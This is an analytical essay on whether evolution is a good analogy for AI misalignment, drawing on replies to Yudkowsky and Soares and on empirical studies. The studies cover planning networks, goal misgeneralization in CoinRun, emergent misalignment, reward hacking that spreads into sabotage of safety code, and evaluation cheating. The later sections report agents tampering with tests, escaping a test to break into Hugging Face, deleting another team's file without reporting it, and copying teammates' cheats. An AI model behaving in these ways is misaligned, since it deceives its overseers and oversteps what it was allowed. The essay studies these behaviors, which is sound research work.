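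Natural selection and AI training can push in opposite directions on the desire for power. Human ambition may exist partly because status brought men more children. An AI's makers wouldn't have to reward it for wanting power, though it could still seek power as a means to some other end.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at MIRI replied that engineers have tools that evolution lacked, but that these won't be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. The colleague described a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the ruler can observe the general only while a coup would fail, and the general may behave differently once one could succeed.

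This answers the point about testing well but is less decisive about interpretability, since a ruler who could read the general's mind might find the plan while the army was still small. The MIRI reply already addresses this possibility. If the ruler altered the general's mind until he stopped wondering whether a coup would work, that change would also have to last after the army had grown.

According to the same reply, the book uses evolution to illustrate that the link between a training target and the aims of a much smarter mind is complicated by default, not to argue that developers will fail because evolution did. The reply then makes the case without evolution, arguing that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that balance one another under training conditions. It adds that today's AI shows signs of such drives, and that companies usually suppress the symptoms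 without finding the cause. For example, a restriction that works in English may fail when the user switches to Portuguese.

### What the analogy has to support

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, also thought that MacAskill had criticized the analogy for failing to do a job that the book never gave it. He reconstructed chapter 4 roughly as follows:

1. Evolution, together with some examples from AI, shows that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well.
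2. Some of the complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to repair.
3. Some appear only after an AI has learned and deliberated a great deal, has reflected on itself and corrected what it found, or has built new AIs.
4. Developers therefore have no realistic chance of removing every complication with anything like their current understanding.

On Gillen's reading, the complicated link shows only that alignment isn't trivial. Difficulties with detection and repair would make alignment harder to some intermediate degree. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the complications that appear late.

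Some invented numbers show how much depends on them. Suppose an AI has 20 independent complications, and its developers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one in time. The chance that they fix all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Now suppose that two of the 20 appear late, and that the developers have only a 20% chance with each of those. The chance of fixing everything becomes

0.95¹⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 1.6%

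Human evolution doesn't supply any of these numbers. The calculation also counts every remaining complication as a failure, although some might do little harm. MacAskill describes current AI as imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. Transformer's *Book Review* raises a related doubt, that the book doesn't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around. Monkeys are only a partly reassuring precedent, since many species are endangered because people want their forests for other uses.

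Gillen allows that MacAskill's list could answer the second premise, since wide testing and interpretability are ways to spot complications, and detailed shaping and training against power-seeking are ways to repair them. He replies that current methods aren't working well, as the strange behavior of existing language models shows, and that MacAskill ignores the complications that appear late. But Gillen also concedes that the chapter offers only brief support, with examples, for the claim that complications are hard to spot, and none for the claim that they are hard to repair.

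A commenter objected that Gillen was holding MacAskill to a standard of precision that the book didn't meet. Gillen had argued that evolution illustrates what happens in a single training run, while the differences MacAskill pointed to concern the whole process of developing an AI. The commenter asked which of those differences couldn't apply to a single run. Gillen replied that he meant gradient descent on a set of training data, without people examining the results and making adjustments. The commenter said this was an extremely narrow meaning of training, and that the book should then have explained how its argument applies to what developers actually do. Gillen didn't remember the book explaining this either, but thought the omission didn't matter for general readers.

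The commenter also pointed out that nobody in this debate is offering a proof. If an argument rests mainly on one consideration, a critic who finds the supporting ones unconvincing can reasonably say that the main one isn't enough. Gillen accepted this.

His reconstruction is still the clearer statement of the argument, but it doesn't make the evolution analogy good evidence for the strong form. The outcome now depends on how well developers can detect and repair unwanted motives. Human evolution provides little evidence about that, because nobody was trying to detect or repair anything.

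### Foxes bred for tameness

Unlike natural selection, selective breeding involves a breeder who decides which qualities to favor and where the animals live, much as AI developers choose rewards and training data. An essay published by Human Progress argues that animal domestication is a better analogy for AI and leads to very different predictions. An AI researcher had earlier suggested, more tentatively, that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would quite likely show both across the range of things humans do now.

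The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment of this kind in the Soviet Union in 1959. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that it started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Only foxes that responded to an experimenter in a friendly way, for example by whining and wagging their tails, could breed. About 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation.

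The standard equation for selective breeding shows how strong this selection was:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit in this additive way, and *R* is the change in one generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females average 1.40, so *S*, the mean of the two, is 1.73. If *h*² is 0.3, average tameness rises by about half a standard deviation per generation. After six generations the average fox would be about as tame as the tamest one in a thousand was at the start.

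The foxes did change quickly. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the original animals reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, but several generations later the foxes were eager for human contact. They also had floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, and no longer mated strictly by season. *Evolution of the sheep coat* reports that more than half of the foxes had the associated traits after 50 years.

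Critics doubt that selection for tameness caused the changes in the foxes' bodies. If it did, the changes might support Yudkowsky and Soares, since Belyaev's selection for behavior would also have altered the foxes' ears. But DNA evidence described in *Fear and Foxes* traces some of the foxes' ancestry to Canada, including fur farms on Prince Edward Island. *Being a Dog* says that breeders had already selected the Canadian stock for docility for more than 50 generations. The founders were therefore far from wild, and some of the famous traits may be older than the experiment. The skull measurements also showed little difference between the tame foxes and farm foxes that nobody had selected for tameness. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes the traits that domestic animals share to disrupted reproduction.

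These criticisms weaken the experiment as a model of how wild animals became domestic and as an example of surprising side effects. But they cast little doubt on the result that matters most for the comparison with AI, that strict selection for friendly behavior made farm foxes friendlier.

It is less clear how deep such changes go. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication typically changes how readily animals show a behavior without altering the basic behavior of the species. In one study, researchers selected red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another but remained as motivated as before to perch and dust-bathe.

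Selecting chickens for friendliness can leave other motives unchanged, such as the desire to bathe in dust, when they don't affect the test for friendliness. A developer who trains an existing model to be helpful might likewise leave earlier tendencies in place. A breeder can tolerate dust-bathing, but some of the model's tendencies could matter more.

### Friendly animals with few options

A defender of the evolution analogy argues that breeding leaves out the most important part of the human example. People went from a life with few choices to one in which they could remake their surroundings, not just move to new ones, and they found many new ways to satisfy old desires. An AI that went from answering questions to controlling its own technology would undergo a similar change. Tame foxes never have, so their friendliness doesn't show what they would do if they had more power than their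 keepers.

The same defender doubts that developers could test for this change safely. Giving an AI real power in small steps wouldn't show what it would do with much more power, and a staged opportunity to take over might not fool it. He compares the staged test to finding out how a person would behave as god-emperor of the galaxy, because no sane subject would believe the setup.

The choice of animals also favors the optimists. Another commenter pointed out that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Each domestication took a long time and is still incomplete. People picked golden retrievers as an example after the breeding had succeeded, but AI developers need the particular system they are building to turn out well.

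These replies show that breeding can't establish that a friendly AI would stay friendly as its powers grew. The human case does include an enormous growth in options, but nobody had first selected people for loyalty to inclusive fitness itself, or corrected them when their desires began to drift. Neither case includes both deliberate shaping and a great increase in power, the combination that developers would face.

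### The case for dropping the analogy

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for their company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) see the reliance on analogy as the book's main weakness. By their count, chapter 4 devotes about 800 words to the aliens and more than 1,400 to Mink, but it presents almost no research on whether real AI has alien motives. They argue that a theory of deep learning is unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts what superintelligent AI will do but nothing testable about earlier systems.

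Like Pope, they think a person's learning resembles gradient descent more closely than evolution does. Their example is a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral. The child will very probably come to agree, so in this case "You do get what you train for". The example works well for a child who stays in that culture but less well over longer periods, since medieval Christian merchants found many ways around the ban on interest as trade gave them more reasons to borrow and lend.

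A commenter answered the complaint about evidence by arguing that some dangerous behavior might not appear until AI is very capable, so sound reasoning should count even without examples. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, takes a middle position, treating the difficulty of alignment as an open question that the book doesn't settle.

In *The evolution argument sucks*, Peralice accepts some of the concern about AI but wants to retire the evolution analogy. Peralice compares the analogy to the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next war. Using that fact to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine would be absurd, because even uncertain figures from that war are far more informative. Peralice thinks that the analogy may have been a reasonable part of a best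 guess in 2005, but that researchers can now study directly how trained AI behaves in new situations.

Peralice gives a personal example of an analogy that failed. In 2015, it seemed very likely to Peralice that any AI that behaved even remotely intelligently would have easily observable goals, because intelligence and goals go together in animals. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations with little or no sign of goals. The example is weaker evidence now that AI agents work on long tasks by themselves than it was when chatbots mostly answered questions.

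The comparison with wars has a weakness, because casualty figures from Ukraine describe the war in question, while experiments on existing models don't describe the more powerful AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Forecasting what such AI will do is more like forecasting the next war, for which both the general record and recent evidence are useful. Direct evidence shouldn't rule out every other consideration, but it should still count for more than evolution, because the next AI will probably resemble current AI much more than it resembles a human ancestor.

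Peralice also objects to keeping evolution as a teaching device. If the analogy isn't accurate enough to support the strong form, it will only make people think they understand how AI works. When a friend asked for a better analogy, peralice had none, and compared the problem to explaining how rockets move in space to someone who knows only motion through air. Nothing in that person's daily life is similar enough, so they have to learn the subject directly.

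One reader agreed with the essay that people should stop arguing from analogies. This reader considered a person's lifetime learning a better analogy, but found experiments on language models even more relevant. Another replied that evolution's failure to instill its "goal" remains relevant until developers know how to reliably put the right goals into an AI.

A third reader rejected peralice's suggestion that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today by distracting earlier generations from the work that led to industry. The reader asked how anyone could measure such an effect. The number of babies people have is easy to measure, and is far above chance but far below the maximum. The reader would probably call an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal inner misaligned, but thought the label was a matter of interpretation and the analogy did little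 to help decide whether it applied.

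## What trained AI systems show

Peralice and Barnett and colleagues wanted evidence from AI itself, and a fair amount now exists. If training works like natural selection in the way the evolution argument supposes, some networks should learn to plan without being programmed to, some should learn proxies that fail in new conditions, and capable models should stray from what their makers intended. Researchers have observed all of this in some form. How well it supports the argument depends on why it happened, because an AI can misbehave for reasons that have no counterpart in human evolution.

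### Planning in a box-pushing game

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal structure, so watching a network play well isn't enough to tell whether it is one. Their concrete example in 2019 was TreeQN, a program designed to search through possible futures. They suggested that ordinary training might one day produce something similar in a network that wasn't designed to search.

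Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found good evidence that training can produce a network that plans. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by a model-free method and has no built-in component for predicting where its moves will lead. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this type solve more puzzles when they get extra time to compute before moving, which suggested planning but might have had another explanation.

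Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, a probe takes the 32 numbers that the network stores for that square and predicts whether a box will later leave it and, if so, in which of four directions. Because there are only five possible answers, the probe needs just 160 weights, which makes it unlikely that the probe is solving the puzzle itself. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with a description of the board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves.

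The routes also changed while the network was computing. Several grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that led nowhere with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before acting, the routes became better predictions of its later actions.

The strongest evidence comes from tampering with the plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to finish, 200 for the player's own path and 200 for the path of a box. Normally the network takes the short way. They then altered its activity *g* at a few squares:

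new *g* = *g* + *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the pattern that a probe learned to associate with answer *k*, such as "never" for the squares on the short path. Adding patterns from probes with random weights served as a comparison. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long path.

| Layer altered | Player's path, learned pattern | Player's path, random pattern | Box's path, learned pattern | Box's path, random pattern |
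|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets. The learned patterns worked much better and far more consistently, so the routes seem to guide the network's behavior.

A second group, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), partly worked out the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that a Sokoban network stores future pushes in particular channels of its memory, with each channel representing one direction. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game. If a planned route runs into an obstacle, a negative value there spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, and another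 route can then replace it.

Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition, which requires a search through options and an explicitly represented objective for ranking them. The network appears to search, but its objective is harder to locate. It extends routes backward from the targets, but Bush and colleagues did not isolate a separate score that it uses to compare plans, and their interventions changed the steps of a plan without changing its purpose. The network qualifies if "get the boxes onto the targets" can count as explicitly represented when it is built into the machinery that extends the routes.

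The result also complicates Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target, which he limited to model-free methods. A model-free method can evidently produce an agent that predicts the results of its actions. But this agent planned to do what its reward favored, so it is an example of learned planning without misalignment. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

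### A rhyme chosen in advance

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, plans rhymes ahead even though it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Internal features that represent "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

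*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns this into a stricter definition. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to prepare for that word in the text before it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant".

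Researchers tested five sizes of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, on choosing between "a" and "an". The smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion weights, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five greatly improved results in cases where the models had failed. Rhyming couplets were harder for the models. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often had a rhyme ready early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

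Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does, so it is easy to overestimate this kind of planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for it in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval 48% to 78%), but had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Those models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

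Some language models plan a few words ahead, and size alone does not determine which ones. They fit the 2019 definition less well than the Sokoban network does. A model that writes toward "rabbit" has a target, but the experiments don't show it ranking possible lines by a stored criterion. Its plan for a rhyme also lasts only one line, whereas people pursue status for decades. Language models can plan for longer by writing out their options before they act, which makes the search visible, but the reasons they write down may not be the ones that decide the outcome.

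### Coins, cheese and keys

Besides requiring planning, the evolution argument predicts that training will sometimes instill a proxy for the rewarded goal. The best-known test uses a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave a network a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

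Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The network still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of ability, in which a network no longer acts competently in new conditions. In a simpler grid world, they checked the distinction by comparing whether a path was better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed set of responses. Their method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, but only about 7% for a path from a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

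The CoinRun experiment is in effect a real version of the maze with red doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. It also counters the objection that the gap between human desires and fitness came from the genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent adjusted the network directly, and the reward was exactly what the designers intended, but the network still learned the wrong thing.

The network had two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward is coming and an actor that chooses the moves, and they learned different wrong things. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the actor went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.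 The actor might therefore have learned the wrong behavior even if the critic had been correct.

Networks learned other proxies in other games. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the network learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network in a maze where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because nothing in training had shown whether color or shape mattered. Fodor found the same ambiguity in frogs that snap at small black specks.

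The closest parallel to human appetites is a game with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. People's appetite for sugar similarly evolved when sugar was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful.

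Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison with evolution themselves. They suggest that networks learn proxies because a proxy can be simpler than the real goal, or because it comes up more often and so gives more frequent guidance. They cite work by Singh and colleagues on optimal rewards for limited agents, in which a simulated bird that valued novelty caught more worms than one that valued only worms. But the preference for going right had no such advantage over a preference for coins, except perhaps that it was easier to learn. Proxies can therefore arise because they help a limited agent or because training fails to rule them out, and human desires probably include some of each kind.

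In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and the network became much better at going to the coin wherever it was. A network that always ran to the right would have missed the coin in at most 2% of levels, so a small loss of reward was enough to change what the network learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the network to later find it anywhere.

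The problem was harder to correct in the maze. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, the network improved, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still brought it close to the cheese. A network that follows a nearly correct proxy loses little reward, so training does little to change the proxy.

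Another remedy addresses Pope's complaint that people, unlike a deployed network, keep learning in the modern world. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and reproduced the original failure. It then tested a different agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, and reports that this agent generalized to the intended goal. A network that can detect that the coin is no longer at the end of the level is more likely to pursue the intended goal than one with fixed weights.

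All these fixes depended on people knowing what had gone wrong. The researchers chose a game in which the coin's position was the obvious thing to vary, and they could see at once when a network ran past the coin. The experiments are good evidence for the weak form of the evolution argument and show that it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to biology. They are much weaker evidence for the strong form, since the gap was small and easy to close. Langosco and colleagues add that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, because a network can pursue the wrong goal without running any internal search.

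### Insecure code and a change of character

Training a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, which no one would expect from CoinRun or evolution. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

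The model's hostility to humans is hard to describe as a proxy, because the extra training had not rewarded it and contained no conversations about humans and AI. In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become hostile. Since the code was the same in both cases, the difference must lie in what the replies implied about whoever was writing them.

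A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which requires it to imitate many kinds of character, from patient teachers to swindlers. Later training makes it play a helpful assistant most of the time. According to the persona explanation, secretly flawed code is more typical of a malicious character than of a helpful one, so training on it shifts the model toward the malicious character, including that character's opinions on other subjects.

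A simple calculation, which only illustrates the idea, shows why the control came out differently. Treat training as a choice between two characters. Each example changes the odds by

new odds of malice = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful)

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at one in a million, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a helpful one to add a flaw without mentioning it. After six examples of such flaws, the odds are even. If a student has asked for the flaw, a helpful programmer is just as likely as a malicious one to supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent strengthens whatever already makes the training examples more likely, though it doesn't literally make this calculation.

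*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, provides more direct evidence by identifying an internal feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the misaligned model's good behavior.

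The human example does little to explain this failure, because natural selection had no ready-made characters to choose from. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can have side effects nobody foresaw, since training on code changed a model's stated views on human freedom. But they expected AI motives to be as strange to us as a taste for sucralose would be to aliens, and this model came to resemble a familiar villain from human fiction. It was also easy to repair, which suggests that the helpful character was still available.

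### Cheating and the sentence that limited its effects

The insecure code examples were artificial, because no company would deliberately train a product that way. A more realistic route to the same problem is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may make the tests report success without doing the task.

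Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by how well the network does when judged by its training reward. A network with the wrong goal does badly, as when it runs past the coin, while one that exploits a flawed reward does well but in a way its makers don't like. Reward hacking therefore resembles the case of the hens that laid more eggs by attacking their neighbors, but not much that of people who use contraception. In the 2019 terms, it begins as a failure of outer alignment.

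In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of what can follow when a model learns to cheat in training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a program early so that it appears to have passed. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behavior got worse on tests of quite different kinds of misconduct. When the researchers asked it to help with code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent.

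When the researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, it kept cheating, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. They changed only the instructions, not the tasks or the flawed tests, and call this method inoculation prompting. The persona explanation accounts for this result as it does for the class on computer security, because cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character.

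One would not expect this from either the usual picture of evolution or the simplest picture of reinforcement learning. The same rewarded act may teach different lessons. Reward may only multiply the size of a weight update, but the update also depends on which internal mechanisms produced the act, and the instruction may change those mechanisms. This fits Turner's description of reward as chiseling patterns of thought into a learner. Developers who use the method have a kind of control that natural selection never had, since no one could have told an early human what a taste for honey was for. The method doesn't stop the cheating, though, and a model that has learned to cheat with permission may still cheat when it shouldn't.

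An Anthropic study published in August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to develop more serious forms of misalignment, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian technology news site InternetUA.

### How often models cheat in late 2026

Cheating is common enough that testers now measure it routinely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, a computer security news site, the methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking unrelated systems, and probing the testing software for the answers. When users challenged the models about cheating, fewer than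 half said that breaking the rules was wrong.

In December, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own figures in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the definition of cheating covers tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

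The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
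| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of Google's models alone range from 8% to nearly 63%. If training by default led to a large gap between a model's behavior and its developers' intentions, one would expect less variation, or at least a steady rise as models became more capable. AISI found no relationship between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and CyberScoop reports that the researchers attribute the differences to how developers train and align their models. This supports the view that developers can correct the problem. But the figures come from tests, and good behavior in a test doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere, as RobertM pointed out about AI that hides its goals. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model that carries out millions of tasks would cheat thousands of times.

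The goals of the agents that cheat are less clear. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

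If METR is right, there is an important difference between these agents and humans. People know what natural selection favored and mostly don't care. An agent that tries hard to learn how its work is scored is more like someone who studies genetics in order to leave as many descendants as possible, and natural selection didn't produce people like that. The agent may be interested in the score only as a means to something else. Even so, its behavior would be a problem for Turner's argument about reward. It would also be dangerous for a reason that the human example doesn't illustrate. An AI could faithfully pursue its training criterion and still do harm, because the criterion was never exactly what its makers wanted.

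*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Of the agents that then saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely cheated alone.

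In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A fixed proxy can't explain a difference that large between agents that presumably had much the same training. They seem to have learned from their neighbors what was normal, which is closer to how people acquire customs than to how a species evolves an appetite. The habit also persisted. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

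Vaid also tested whether catching the cheats would help. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.
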